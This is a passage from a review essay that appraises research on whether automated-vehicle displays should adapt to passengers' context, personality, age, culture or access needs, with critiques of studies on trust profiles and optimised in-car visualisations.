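Three of the same researchers later reached a rather different conclusion in *Looking at HMI Concepts for Highly Automated Vehicles* (Hollander, Hartwich and Krems, 2022). Fifty people, who may well be the same people as in the earlier study, took three identical rides with the same three kinds of screen. They looked at the central screen more with the permanent and context-adaptive displays than with the speedometer, but neither their gaze nor their trust differed much between those two displays. Hollander and colleagues favour the context-adaptive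 display because the permanent one seemed to add nothing. For now this is the better-supported recommendation, and it doesn't require the car to know anything about the passenger.

That recommendation is for passengers, however, and a driver at a lower level of automation may find a changing display distracting. *Context-adaptive availability notifications for an sae level 3 automation* describes a simulator study in which 30 people tried a display that told them when the automation would be available. The researchers expected it to improve acceptance and keep drivers' eyes on the road during manual driving. They could not confirm any of their hypotheses, and drivers' gaze suggested that the display distracted them more.

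### Wanting more information

People who trust the car less do report needing more information. *In the Passenger Seat* (Hartwich, Schmidt and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment that preceded the three-ride one and also had 50 participants, 26 with lower trust and 24 with higher trust. They took two simulated rides with identical manoeuvres, one driven by an automated system and one by a human. They rated the automated ride less pleasant in every respect, and the lower-trust group reported a greater need for information during it.

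However, the two groups largely agreed on which information mattered most. Both put the current speed, the next manoeuvre, the surrounding traffic and the automation's status near the top. The lower-trust group rated almost everything more important, while the higher-trust group's ratings depended more on the situation. This suggests giving everyone the same kinds of information but varying how much is shown and when, which is why the follow-up compared showing detail permanently with showing it occasionally.

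People who want more information may not benefit from getting it. Passengers with lower initial trust asked for more, and the follow-up tested whether giving it to them helped. Their trust was not detectably higher when they got the information all the time than when they got it a quarter of the time.

Similar caution applies to the link between trust and feedback in *Evaluating feedback requirements for trust calibration in automated vehicles* (Wintersberger, Janotta and colleagues, 2021). The researchers first had 21 people ride in a fully automated car in virtual reality. They wanted to know the car's status and intentions, and preferred to get this information visually. The researchers then showed 56 people videos taken from inside an automated car and asked them to pick the things outside that they wanted feedback about. This appears to be the same set of 56 interviews mentioned earlier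 and described in *Explainable Automation* (2020), in which people with lower trust tended to want more feedback.

A correlation like this can come from differences between situations as well as differences between people. If everyone wanted two objects marked on an empty road and six at a busy crossing, and trusted the car less at the crossing, trust and the desire for feedback would be strongly correlated even if all 56 people were identical. The display should then adapt to the context but treat everyone alike. A user-adaptive display makes sense only if some people want more than others *in the same situation*. The comparison by Hartwich and colleagues is more informative on this point because both groups took the same ride.

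The German project STADT:up, which studied automated driving in cities, has reported both kinds of difference. The design agency Ergosign worked on the project's displays for passengers. In *STADT:up*, an update for the agency, Flohr, Barra and colleagues (2025) wrote that people's need for information depended strongly on how dangerous the situation felt. Barra, Demesmaeker and colleagues (2026) added in *STADT:up Conclusion* that the need was also "highly individual". Some people wanted continuous, detailed feedback to feel safe, while others found the same amount disruptive.

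The agency tested its overall design, which included an augmented-reality windscreen and voice announcements, on 30 people in Berlin in the second half of 2025. Barra and colleagues state that showing what the car perceived and how it assessed the situation measurably increased trust, but they give no figures and do not say who gained most or whether anyone's trust fell. Their account is decent evidence that people differ in what they like, but it leaves open whether the windscreen's effect varied from person to person. Even if the agency had split its participants into two groups of 15, it would have had a good chance of detecting a difference between the groups' trust gains only if that difference exceeded one standard deviation.

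For its next tests, the agency moved to four-minute rides in virtual reality. During the rides, people listened to a series of letters and raised an arm when they heard certain ones. Mental load rose with the number of displays and announcements active at once, and people found it especially distracting when the car spoke and showed text at the same time. This looks more like a limit that designers should respect for all users than a difference between users.

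### Opposite effects behind a flat average

Another part of the experiment by Kacperski and colleagues gives the clearest sign that a display feature can attract some people and put off others. Half the participants learned that they could choose how much information the car gave them. For example, they could switch off the spoken account of the route or the background reasons for a detour. Those who watched the simulated ride could try the buttons for these settings, and the rest only saw them in a picture.

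On average, the option did not significantly change people's intention to use such a car, their trust or their other ratings. But it raised the intention to use the car among younger people and those with less education, and lowered it among older people and university graduates. The reported coefficients imply a rise of roughly 0.2 points on the seven-point scale for someone one standard deviation younger than average, and a fall of nearly 0.4 for someone one standard deviation older. The researchers had expected the option to raise older people's intention, thinking that a sense of control would reassure them. Education also changed the option's effect on trust in the same direction, but age had no significant influence on that effect.

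These results also have weaknesses. Three of the eight interactions involving the option were significant, none at the stricter 0.01 level, and the confidence interval for age and intention only just excluded zero. People who saw the option also had to rate how helpful it was, which the control group did not, and that question may have changed how they thought about the car. No participants rode in a vehicle. The experiment also tested the *offer* of a choice, so it doesn't show whether older people would be better off with more information or less.

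### Who learns from information about reliability?

None of these experiments tested whether a display makes trust more accurate for some people than for others. *Two Routes to Trust Calibration*, an online study with 519 participants, comes closer. It introduced people to a car that could drive itself but might need them to take over. Some read that the system's reliability was high and others that it was low, and the brand's reputation also varied. Both kinds of information influenced trust, but people with a high need for cognition, who tend to enjoy thinking things through, relied more on the reliability information.

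Need for cognition therefore moderated how strongly trust responded to a stated difference in capability. That responsiveness is closer to calibration than comfort is. People read this information before any drive, so it shaped their initial trust. Similar information displayed in the middle of a busy junction might work quite differently, even for people who like to think things through.

Calls to tailor information to the individual are easier to find than tests of this kind. *What Did My Car Say?* (2024), a study of errors in cars' explanations, cites several calls to fit explanations to a person's traits and experience. To test whether this improves calibration, researchers would have to vary the car's capability as well as the display and the user. In the earlier example of the car that drives poorly in fog, the display made trust fall 3 points further between clear weather and fog.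 If that figure were 5 for people who study the screen and 1 for people who glance at it, the average would still be 3 in an evenly split group, but half the passengers would hardly have noticed that the car was struggling.

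## Which differences between users should change what is shown?

Displays should change when a person cannot see, hear or understand them. The evidence for adapting displays to someone's personality, age or "trust profile" is much weaker. Most studies of these characteristics show only that they predict trust, and a characteristic can predict trust without changing how a display affects people.

| Difference | Does it predict trust? | Does it change a display's effect? | Does it change what a person can perceive? |
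|---|---|---|---|
| Personality and tendency to trust | The tendency to trust does; results for personality are mixed | A few signs, mainly for reliability information and takeover warnings | No |
| Anxiety and low self-esteem | Yes, moderately | No sign of it in one small experiment | Not directly |
| Experience | Usually | Some people say they need less information later | No |
| Age | Results conflict | Possibly, in an experiment with eight older drivers | Often, as sight and hearing decline |
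| Culture | Results conflict | Possibly, for explanations | Yes, if the person doesn't know the display's language |
| Disability | Little evidence | On usability but not on trust, in one small study | Often |

### Personality and anxiety

People who feel anxious before a ride in an automated car tend to trust it less. In *Scared to Trust?*, Kraus, Scholz and colleagues (2020) gave 47 people questionnaires about their personality and how anxious they felt at that moment. The participants then spent about five minutes in a simulated car that could overtake by itself on a motorway, and rated their trust in it. Anxiety had a correlation of −0.40 with trust, accounting for 16% of the variation. People with more self-esteem trusted the car more (0.37), as did people with more self-efficacy, the belief that one can cope with demands (0.29). Depressive symptoms and the sense of controlling one's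 own fate had weaker correlations with trust, neither of them significant.

Kraus and colleagues argue that low self-esteem reduces trust by making people anxious. People one standard deviation higher in self-esteem were about 0.61 standard deviations less anxious, and people one standard deviation more anxious trusted the car about 0.41 standard deviations less. The researchers multiplied these two figures to estimate that self-esteem had an indirect effect on trust of about 0.25. But participants rated their anxiety before they were introduced to the automated car, so they may have been nervous about the experiment or about life in general. The researchers also didn't manipulate anxiety to test whether it affects trust.

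A designer needs to know whether anxious people respond differently to information. The experiment offers a partial test, because it appears to be the one described earlier in which some drivers learned beforehand why the sensors might fail. None of the traits interacted significantly with how much the drivers had learned. But with roughly 23 people in each group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting only a very large difference, such as a correlation of −0.7 between anxiety and trust in one group and none in the other. The drivers also got this information before the drive, and showing it during the drive might have a different effect.

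Research on takeover warnings offers a hint that a warning's effect depends on the driver's personality. In *Understanding trust calibration in automated driving*, Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) ran two simulator experiments and found that neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and other negative emotions, had a significant effect with a countdown warning compared with a content warning. But drivers overall trusted the system more when it warned them in two stages, first asking them to monitor the road and then to take over. A carmaker could make that improvement for every driver without assessing anyone's personality.

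*From Initial to Situational Automation Trust* (Tang, Lu and You, 2026) makes the most specific proposal for adapting to personality. It proposes identifying drivers who readily trust other people when those drivers first set up the car, and giving them stronger alerts. The study tested 30 young men who had never used driver assistance. Those who scored higher on a scale of trust in other people had less initial trust in automation, yet their reactions slowed more when they went from manual driving to Level 2. Tang and colleagues suggest that such drivers unconsciously treat the automation as a teammate and leave the work to it. They did not test the stronger alerts.

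Their evidence is too weak to justify doing this:

- The link with reaction time had a p-value of 0.035 and was one of dozens of relationships they examined.
- Everyone drove the fully automated, manual and Level 2 versions in the same order.
- The reported slope is 0.60. If that means 0.60 seconds for each standard deviation of interpersonal trust, it is larger than the reported spread of reaction times allows.
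- Tang and colleagues say that neurotic people project their wariness of others onto machines, but in their data the more neurotic men trusted other people more.

Initial trust in automation did not reliably predict how much these men monitored the car, how well they detected hazards or how quickly they braked. If this holds more widely, a carmaker that used a trust questionnaire to decide who needs stronger alerts would often choose the wrong drivers.

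### Sorting people into trust profiles

Some researchers sort people by many characteristics at once. In *Building Contextualized Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Avetisyan, Ayoub and colleagues (2024) had 70 university students (average age 21) play Tetris in a simulated Level 3 car. Each student faced eight situations that might require a takeover. For one group, all eight takeover requests were necessary. For another, four were false alarms, and for the third, the car failed to detect four of the eight hazards. The students rated their trust from 0 to 10 every 25 seconds.

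The researchers described each student with 48 numbers, all rescaled to run from 0 to 1. These covered personality, general and initial trust, trust during the drive, emotions and the car's type of error. They then used k-means clustering, which works like this:

1. Choose the number of groups, here three, and place a centre for each.
2. Assign every person to the nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average position of the people assigned to it.
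4. Repeat the second and third steps until nobody changes group.

The resulting profiles had these average levels of trust, also on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Profile | People | General tendency to trust | Initial trust | Trust during the drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident copilots | 31 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Myopic pragmatists | 23 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Reluctant automators | 16 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.45 |

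The copilots' trust tended to rise during the drive, the pragmatists' trust went up and down with recent events, and the reluctant automators' trust stayed low or fell. In an earlier version of the study, *Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Avetisyan, Ayoub and colleagues (2023) called these groups believers, oscillators and disbelievers.

K-means will produce three groups even if people don't fall into three types. If nine people score from 1 to 9, one point apart, it will group them as 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9, even though the scores are evenly spaced. The researchers checked their groups by plotting the data in a simplified form, and saw three clusters there too. But seventy people is a small sample for 48 dimensions, and another sample might divide differently.

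The study's most impressive figure is an F1 score of 0.90 for predicting a person's profile. F1 combines two rates. For the reluctant automators, precision is the share of people labelled reluctant who really belong to that group, and recall is the share of the group that the model finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A score of 1 would be perfect. But the researchers had made the groups from the same 48 numbers the model used to predict them, so the model had to recover a sorting rule. That is much easier than predicting how a new driver will behave.

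There is even a mathematical reason to expect a high score. If *x* is a person's list of numbers and *c* is a centre, the squared distance between them is

‖*x* − *c*‖² = ‖*x*‖² − 2*c*·*x* + ‖*c*‖²

The first term is the same for every centre, so the nearest centre is the one with the largest value of *c*·*x* − ‖*c*‖²/2, which is a weighted sum of the person's numbers plus a constant. The best-performing model, multinomial logistic regression, also assigns each person to the group with the largest weighted sum plus a constant. It could therefore, in principle, reproduce the clusters exactly, even if they had no importance outside this experiment.

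A car also could not use this model to choose a display at the start of a first drive. The best version used 25 of the 48 inputs, and 13 of these were emotions that the students rated after driving. The most influential input was the type of error the car had made, which alone gave an F1 of 0.52. Some students may therefore have been classed as "reluctant automators" partly because their car repeatedly failed to detect things.

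Personality contributed little. Of five broad traits, only agreeableness differed significantly, and even that result is doubtful because the paper gives a p-value of 0.033, but its test statistic corresponds to about 0.09.

### Which display would each profile need?

Avetisyan and colleagues suggest a different design for each profile but did not test any of them:

| Profile | Suggested design | Possible problem |
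|---|---|---|
| Confident copilots | Show the system's limits and when it will ask for a takeover | Some may trust a car that deserves it |
| Myopic pragmatists | Reassure them after successful manoeuvres so that their trust is steadier | Their trust may be falling for good reason |
| Reluctant automators | Explain decisions in more detail when they become anxious, and introduce automation gradually | Explanations that reveal mistakes can increase anxiety |

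The suggestion for the pragmatists could make calibration worse. Some of them may have overreacted to single events, but the profile doesn't distinguish them from people whose trust sensibly followed the car's performance. A display that steadied everyone's trust would remove the useful changes along with the excessive ones.

The paper argues that more information alone won't overcome the barrier created by reluctant automators' emotions and personality, yet it proposes giving them more detailed explanations when they are anxious. The two positions could be compatible if the extra detail helps a little, but this needs testing.

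Such a test would first assign people to profiles and then give each person a display at random. If the profiles are useful, trust should be better calibrated among people who receive the display for their own profile than among people who receive the single display that works best overall. *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021) instead uses clusters to tailor predictions of trust to the kind of person, but even good predictions would not establish which display to show.

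### Do the differences last?

If differences in trust disappear after a few rides, a display based on them will soon be out of date. Trust does seem to vary with experience. *What Did My Car Say?*, a simulated-driving study of 232 people, found that those with more expertise tended to trust automated vehicles more, and that both expertise and trust were associated with greater comfort and confidence in the car's driving. But the kind of experience seems to matter. An earlier study, described by Avetisyan and colleagues, found that knowing about automated vehicles generally increased trust in them, while experience of ordinary driving decreased it.

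Some differences between users fade quickly. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021) showed 42 students videos of a Level 3 car. Half of the students first watched ten videos in which the car failed, and the other half watched ten in which it succeeded. Everyone then watched 20 more, in which the car failed one, four or six times (95%, 80% or 70% accuracy). Each student completed a session at every accuracy level, with sessions two days apart, and rewatched the same ten opening videos each time.

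Trust soon followed the car's performance. With the 70% car, average trust on a seven-point scale rose from 1.56 after the ten failures to 3.30 one video later. In the other group, it fell from 5.45 after the ten successes to 4.33 one video later. Over the 20 test videos, both groups trusted the 95% car most and the 70% car least, and the groups' overall ratings did not differ significantly.

The starting condition didn't disappear completely, though. The overall rating averaged six statements, several of them about how well the car had performed. On the statement "I trust the automation in this situation", the groups still differed (p = 0.045). Their behaviour differed as well. Before seeing what the car would do, participants said whether they would take over, and afterwards they could change their minds. People who had started with successes more often made a first choice that matched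 the car's performance, while people who had started with failures changed their minds more often. (The paper's abstract has the second result the wrong way round.)

A matching choice doesn't necessarily show better judgement. With the 70% car, someone who never took over would have matched in 14 of the 20 videos, and someone who always took over in only 6, so the first group could have done better simply by relying on the car more. The starting condition was about four minutes of video, so the rapid fading of its effect doesn't show that a lifelong wariness of machines would fade too.

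Qu and colleagues found more persistent differences between users over a longer period. Trust rose during early use and had dropped four months later, though it was still higher than before the experiment. Initial trust and the general tendency to trust had a stable influence, so a person's starting point may continue to matter even as their trust changes. The drop also suggests that a display that shows less as people gain experience should account for how recent that experience is. Someone returning to a robotaxi after four months might want to see more again.

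People's interest in information can change within a day. In *The future of mobility-as-a-service* (Hunter, Ulwelling and colleagues, 2023), 48 people rode in a simulated car and on a small vehicle that travelled along pavements, three hours apart. Boxes marked pedestrians and traffic lights, and a voice announced difficult decisions, such as "yellow light ahead; continuing". In interviews afterwards, 14 people praised the voice alerts, often because the alerts helped them understand what the vehicle was doing. Ten found them hard to notice, easy to ignore or redundant.

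One participant said the voice had been helpful at first and "very unnecessary" by the end, so a person's preference can change within a day. The 14 people who seemed to prefer a voice and the 10 who seemed to prefer quiet may therefore not need different designs. Hunter and colleagues favour transparency that adapts to individual preferences and over time. A simpler design would reduce routine announcements for everyone after a few rides and let people turn them back on.

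The experiment didn't test either design. All participants heard the alerts, and the vehicles made no errors, so ignoring the alerts put nobody in danger. At Level 2, reducing information could be harmful because drivers tend to forget limitations they never encounter, as the cruise-control study showed. A car might reasonably stop announcing every yellow light, but it should still warn an experienced driver about a rare situation it can't handle.

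### Age, gender and culture

Demographic groups are poor guides to what any one person needs. Avetisyan and colleagues cite a survey in which 45.2% of people aged 60 and over had greater concerns about automated vehicles, compared with 26.1% of those aged 18 to 29. They also cite experiments in which older adults were more likely to overtrust automation. Both results can be right, since a person may worry about a car she has never used and then rely too much on one that seems to drive well. A designer therefore can't tell from age alone whether to raise or lower a person's trust.

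*Drivers' Age and Automated Vehicle Explanations* (2021) tested whether age changes the effect of explanations. Forty people took four drives in a simulated Level 4 car, which gave no explanation, explained its action beforehand, explained it afterwards, or explained it and asked for permission, as in "Unclear lane lines—reroute?" The researchers concluded that age affects when explanations promote trust and reduce anxiety, although they also found similarities between the age groups.

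This is a better kind of evidence than a survey, because every participant experienced every type of explanation. But only eight participants were 55 or older. The "middle-aged" group covered ages 25 to 54 and had an average age of 30, so few of its members were middle-aged in the usual sense. The researchers also planned the sample around an effect size of 0.5, which they call medium but which is large for the kind of test they used. Their results justify studying age further, but not adding an "over-55" setting to a car.

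Gender has similar limitations. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) notes that studies commonly find men more willing than women to adopt automated vehicles, but that attitudes to risk or anxiety about vehicles may explain the difference. If anxiety explains it, a display chosen by gender would be wrong for calm women and anxious men.

The same work describes findings on culture as conflicting. It also mentions a study that attributed differences in trust in AI between Black and white participants to earlier experiences of institutional discrimination. Someone who distrusts a company for that reason may not be mistaken about how well its car detects cyclists, in which case showing the cyclists more clearly would not address their distrust.

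Explanations may work better in some cultures than in others. Avetisyan and colleagues describe research in which people from East Asian countries, including China, Japan and South Korea, trusted automated vehicles more than people from Western Europe and the United States did when the vehicles gave explanations. Unless the gap in trust was different without explanations, this doesn't show that culture changes their effect.

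Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Calibration*, plan an experiment that could relate culture more directly to calibration, though it involves a sorting game rather than driving. About 100 Americans would decide how much work to give a robot that can handle 20%, 50% or 80% of the pieces in time. At each level, the researchers would estimate how trust depends on personality and cultural norms:

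*T* = *μ* + *β*₁*X*₁ + … + *β*ₙ*X*ₙ + *ε*

Here *T* is a person's trust, *μ* is the average, each *X* is a trait, each *β* is the strength of that trait's influence, and *ε* is whatever the traits don't explain. Suppose one extra point on a trait adds 5 points of trust at every level of robot capability. People with more of the trait then trust robots more, but they distinguish capable robots from weak ones just as well. If the extra point instead adds 10 points of trust for the weakest robot and 2 for the strongest, their trust follows capability less closely. A display that makes the robot's limits more obvious would be most justified for these people.

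### Access needs

A preference affects whether someone likes or uses information, while an access need determines whether it reaches them at all. A designer can add sound for blind passengers without experimental evidence that they gain less trust from a silent animation, but experiments can help decide what the sound should convey.

Colley, Aescht and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments*, tested this with 35 people, 12 of whom had visual impairments ranging from moderate impairment to blindness. Everyone watched or listened to three videos of the same ride in a fully automated car. A high-contrast dashboard stayed the same, but the amount of sound differed:

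| Version | What people heard | Mean trust, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Safety-related sounds only | 3.10 |
| Medium | Also what the car was doing, and news about the route | 3.97 |
| High | Also sights along the way and a description of the destination | 3.94 |

Both the medium and high versions produced significantly more trust than the low one. This effect did not differ significantly between sighted and visually impaired people, but the effect on practical usability did. Visually impaired people's usability ratings rose more from low to medium than those of sighted people. From medium to high, their ratings fell, while those of sighted people stayed about the same.

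Colley and colleagues conclude that the medium version gave people enough information. That is plausible for the group as a whole, but the high version added both landmarks, such as a statue of Albert Einstein, and information at the destination, such as which side of the car is safe to get out on. Few people need to know about the landmarks, but a blind passenger may well need the information at the destination, and one who took part praised it. An experiment that added the two separately might find that passengers want the destination information but not the landmarks.

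The visually impaired participants also differed a good deal from one another. One wanted to switch off the sightseeing information. Another, who was blind, wanted to hear the current speed and how much of the journey was complete. Only people with some remaining sight could check the spoken messages against the dashboard. A single "visually impaired" mode would therefore suit many of them badly, but a study of 12 people is too small to show how many modes would be enough.

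Sound also has a limitation for calibrating trust that doesn't appear in the trust ratings. If the car announces only the pedestrians it detects, a blind passenger can't look outside to check, so she hears silence both when there are no pedestrians and when the car has missed one. Announcements can increase her trust, but she has no reason to reduce it when the car misses someone. She depends more than a sighted passenger on the car reporting its own difficulties, such as a dirty sensor or an unexpected stop.

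No passenger in a Level 4 taxi has to take over control. Colley and colleagues reject displays of uncertainty for people with disabilities, arguing that they can't take over. But a passenger who is warned of uncertainty can still call for help or request a stop somewhere safe, if the controls are accessible.

Many older passengers also have access needs, because sight, hearing and processing speed tend to decline with age. Larger text or a slower voice would help them regardless of how much they trust the car. *Driving Towards Inclusion* (2024), a review of accessibility in automated vehicles, reports that people over 60 are more concerned about safety but tend to be interested in learning about the technology and trying it. It also describes human-like conversational agents as increasing passengers' trust and making them more forgiving of unreliability, which does not help calibration if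 the car is unreliable.

Deaf passengers, by contrast, would have missed every spoken explanation in the virtual-reality rides described earlier. Text, symbols or vibration could carry the same information, although text is harder to take in while watching the road. People with cognitive impairments might need fewer words, familiar pictures or more time before the next message. These are reasonable starting points, but only tests with the people concerned can show whether they work.

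### Who is missing from the samples?

The experiments on individual differences mostly used a rather narrow range of individuals:

| Study | Participants | Average age |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 30 men | 20 |
| Avetisyan and colleagues | 70 students | 21 |
| Ayoub and colleagues | 42 students | 25 |
| Kraus and colleagues | 47 people recruited at a university | 27 |
| Colley and colleagues | 35 people, 12 with visual impairments | 33 |
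| *Drivers' Age and Automated Vehicle Explanations* | 40 people, 8 of them 55 or older | 35 |

Some of the usual recruitment rules exclude people whose needs differ most. Hunter and colleagues tested voice alerts only on people who reported no hearing impairment, and excluded anyone who needed glasses because the headset couldn't accommodate glasses. The Michigan researchers screened participants for sight and hearing problems. This makes it easier to isolate the effect of age, but their eight older drivers may have heard the spoken explanations better than many people their age would.

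All of these experiments except the study of visual impairment recruited people who could legally drive. This makes sense for research on Level 2 or Level 3, but much less for research on Level 4 taxis, which could be especially valuable to people who have never been able to drive or have had to stop.

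## Can users' own choices and ratings set the display?

Users can help produce a display they like by rating a series of designs, but the experiments so far have not tested whether that display makes their trust more accurate. A design's score also depends partly on how much people trust the car, so a display that hid the car's mistakes could score higher than one that revealed them.

Asking users at least avoids having to guess from their personality test results or age group which display will suit them. A settings menu lets them choose directly, while optimisation software shows them one design after another and uses their ratings to select the next.

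### Choosing from a menu

In 2015, Normark had 20 people try a prototype that let them change the size, position and colour of icons on a car's screens. They found it flexible and easy to use, and all said they would want it in their own cars. Normark found no harm to their driving in a simulator, although a study this small could easily miss a moderate effect.

People can like having a settings menu without using it well. As part of a larger experiment, *OptiCarVis* (Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 2025) had 19 people design the display of a simulated Level 4 car using checkboxes and sliders, with a live preview. They tended to switch on nearly everything and make it fairly opaque, perhaps out of curiosity. After a three-minute ride with their own designs, they rated perceived safety at −0.70 on average, on a scale from −3 to 3. People who rode with a design averaged from eight experts' choices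 gave an average of −0.25, so designing their own display didn't seem to make people feel safer.

One likely reason is that a menu requires people to predict what they will want. Someone who has never ridden in a driverless car can't easily tell whether a symbol above every pedestrian will reassure or annoy her. But the experiment tested menus under less favorable conditions than ordinary use would offer. Participants chose their settings once, before the test ride, whereas a car's owner could reopen the menu after a week and switch off the features she didn't want.

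Menus have other drawbacks. Unless the designer limits the options, users can make icons overlap or choose colours with too little contrast. Being offered a choice of information may itself put some people off, as the German experiment with older people and graduates suggested. Still, a passenger who switches off the sightseeing announcements knows what she has changed and how to undo it.

### Learning from ratings

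Rating a ride is easier than translating a vague feeling into slider positions. In OptiCarVis, the ratings fed a method called multi-objective Bayesian optimisation. It suits problems where each test is expensive and nobody can write down a formula for how the design affects the result. It works like this:

1. Describe the display as a list of numbers. OptiCarVis used 16. Seven switched elements on or off: coloured overlays on detected objects, symbols for pedestrians' intentions, other vehicles' predicted paths, the car's own planned path, outlines of cars hidden behind buildings, markers where outside sensors were helping the car, and a panel with the speed, time and destination. Five more numbers set how transparent some of these elements were, and four set their size.
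2. Show the rider one design during a short ride, here 33 seconds long.
3. Ask for ratings. Riders rated their trust, perceived safety and mental workload, how predictable the car was, how acceptable they found the display and how good it looked. The software put all six ratings on a scale from −1 to 1 and reversed the one for workload, so that higher was always better.
4. Fit a statistical model of how the ratings depend on the 16 numbers. The model, a Gaussian process, predicts each rating for designs the rider hasn't seen, relying most on her ratings of similar designs. It also estimates how uncertain each prediction is, and the uncertainty grows for designs unlike any she has tried.
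5. Use the model to pick the next design, then repeat from the second step.

With six ratings, there is usually no single best design. A design dominates another if it is at least as good on every rating and better on at least one. The designs that no other design dominates form the Pareto front, which is the set of best trade-offs found so far. Here is an invented example with only two ratings, each out of 10:

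| Design | Trust | Ease (low mental workload) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 7 |
| C | 4 | 6 |

B dominates C, but neither A nor B dominates the other, so A and B form the Pareto front. Someone still has to decide how much ease to give up for more trust.

To choose what to try next, the software measures how much a new design could extend the front. Each design can be drawn as a rectangle whose sides are its ratings for trust and ease. A covers 8 × 3 = 24 and B covers 5 × 7 = 35. They overlap by 5 × 3 = 15, so together they cover 44. A design that scored 7 for trust and 6 for ease would raise the total to 50, a gain of 6.

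The software has to estimate the gain before the ride. If the model predicts with certainty that a new design would score the same as B, the expected gain is zero. Now suppose it predicts that another design would certainly score 7 for ease and has an even chance of scoring 3 or 7 for trust. This design's average scores are the same as B's, but a 7 for trust would add 8 to the total and a 3 would add nothing, so its expected gain is 4. The method therefore sometimes tries designs about which it has little information. The same principle applies with six ratings, except that the rectangles become six-dimensional.

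In OptiCarVis, riders who started from random designs took five rides to give the model initial data, then up to ten more with designs the model chose. At most 15 rides is very little data for setting 16 design values, since the seven on/off switches alone allow 128 combinations. The result is best understood as a good design from a small, guided sample, and a rider might like many untested designs just as much.

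### What the optimised displays achieved

The full experiment took place online, with 117 US adults in six groups:

| How the group got its display | People | Minutes of riding and designing |
|---|---|---|
| No display | 21 | 3 |
| Average of eight experts' designs | 19 | 3 |
| Own design | 19 | Up to 12 |
| Optimiser, starting from random designs | 18 | 11.25 |
| Optimiser, starting from the experts' average | 22 | 8.5 |
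| Optimiser, starting from the rider's own design | 18 | 8.5, plus designing |

Trust averaged 3.94 out of 5 with the random start and 3.95 with the expert start, both significantly higher than the 3.04 for the experts' averaged design. All three optimised groups also reported less mental workload than people who had the experts' design or their own design. The optimiser's starting point made no significant difference to any rating.

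However, trust was not significantly higher with any optimised display than with no display. The only significant advantage over no display was in how predictable the car seemed, which people rated 4.03 with the random start and 3.08 without a display. The differences in acceptance were not significant (p = 0.073), although the abstract also says the method improved acceptance.

The experts' design was probably a weak competitor. It averaged their choices by including every element that at least half of them had kept. That turned out to be all seven elements, even though six of the eight experts had switched off at least one. Averaging people's choices can produce a design that few of them would have chosen.

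The optimised designs, by contrast, had many elements switched off. All eight experts had included the panel with the speed and destination, but most riders' optimised designs left it out. One participant felt more comfortable "not really seeing much of what the 'car' was 'thinking'". Removing clutter may therefore explain much of the improvement over the experts' design. It's less clear that riders preferred so little information, because a random starting design has about half its elements switched off.

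### Does the optimiser deserve the credit?

Jansen and colleagues compared the groups in a way that favoured the optimiser. For the optimised groups, they used the ratings of every design on each rider's Pareto front, which leaves out designs that another design matched or beat on every measure. People with the experts' design or their own had rated only one design, so their rating counted even if it was poor.

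Selection like this can create an apparent improvement by chance. Suppose a participant trusts the car equally with every design, but their ratings vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The highest of 15 such ratings will average about 0.87 points above their true trust. The bias in OptiCarVis should be smaller, because a design could reach the front through any of six ratings, but the observed advantage in trust was only 0.9 points. The published effect sizes also imply that the main tests treated about 360 ratings from 117 people as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

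The optimised groups also had more experience with the car. They watched it handle the same 33-second route up to 15 times without an accident, while people with the experts' design saw only the three-minute test ride. The test route was new to everyone, which helps but doesn't remove the difference in experience.

Riders may also have expected the design to improve. Jansen and colleagues didn't explain the optimisation to them in detail, but did tell them in the instructions, "The vehicle will adapt its design based on your feedback." A rider who has been told this and has answered the same questions ten times may well rate the last design higher than the first.

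Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, tested both explanations outside driving. In two experiments, with 144 and 94 people, software sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. It was right 80% of the time in each of three rounds, but people's estimates of its accuracy rose, even among those who gave no corrections and had no reason to expect an update. In another experiment, with 107 people, the software looked for faces in photographs with the same constant accuracy, and people's estimates fell.

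Repetition can therefore raise or lower people's opinion of a system that hasn't changed. The evidence on expectations is more favourable to the optimiser, because telling people in the face experiment that the software was learning from their feedback did not significantly change their trust in it or their estimates of its accuracy.

The most serious limitation for calibration is that the overlays in OptiCarVis never made a mistake. The researchers told participants that the car "attempts to assess the situation", to suggest that it might fail, but the display always marked every relevant object. If it had sometimes failed to mark a cyclist, passengers who noticed would probably have rated trust, safety and predictability lower, and the software would have learned to switch the overlays off. The ratings would then have recovered even though the car was still missing cyclists.

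### Three days of adjustment

*Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (Colley, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) followed 74 people for three days. The first day used the procedure and results of OptiCarVis. The researchers then randomly divided everyone who had a display into two groups. One group kept its first-day design, while the optimiser kept adjusting the other group's designs for one more round each day. Everyone took one three-minute ride on each of the second and third days.

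These are the averages for the group whose designs kept changing:

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, 1 to 5 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Perceived safety, −3 to 3 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Mental workload, 1 to 20 | 7.3 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Usefulness of the display, 1 to 7 | 5.9 | 6.4 | 6.6 |

Over all three days, this group trusted the car significantly more than the group with frozen designs. But that comparison includes the first day, before the researchers had treated the groups differently. Growth in the trust gap after that day would be better evidence of an effect, but it was not significant (the reported statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.08). The rise from 4.3 to 4.7 is therefore weak evidence that continued optimisation increases trust.

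The gap did grow significantly for perceived safety, workload, usefulness, looks and satisfaction. For usefulness and looks, the gap grew partly because ratings of the frozen designs fell. The optimiser may have kept improving its designs, or people may tire of an unchanging display and enjoy a new one. A third group whose designs changed at random each day would help distinguish these explanations. Colley and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to novelty and repeated exposure.

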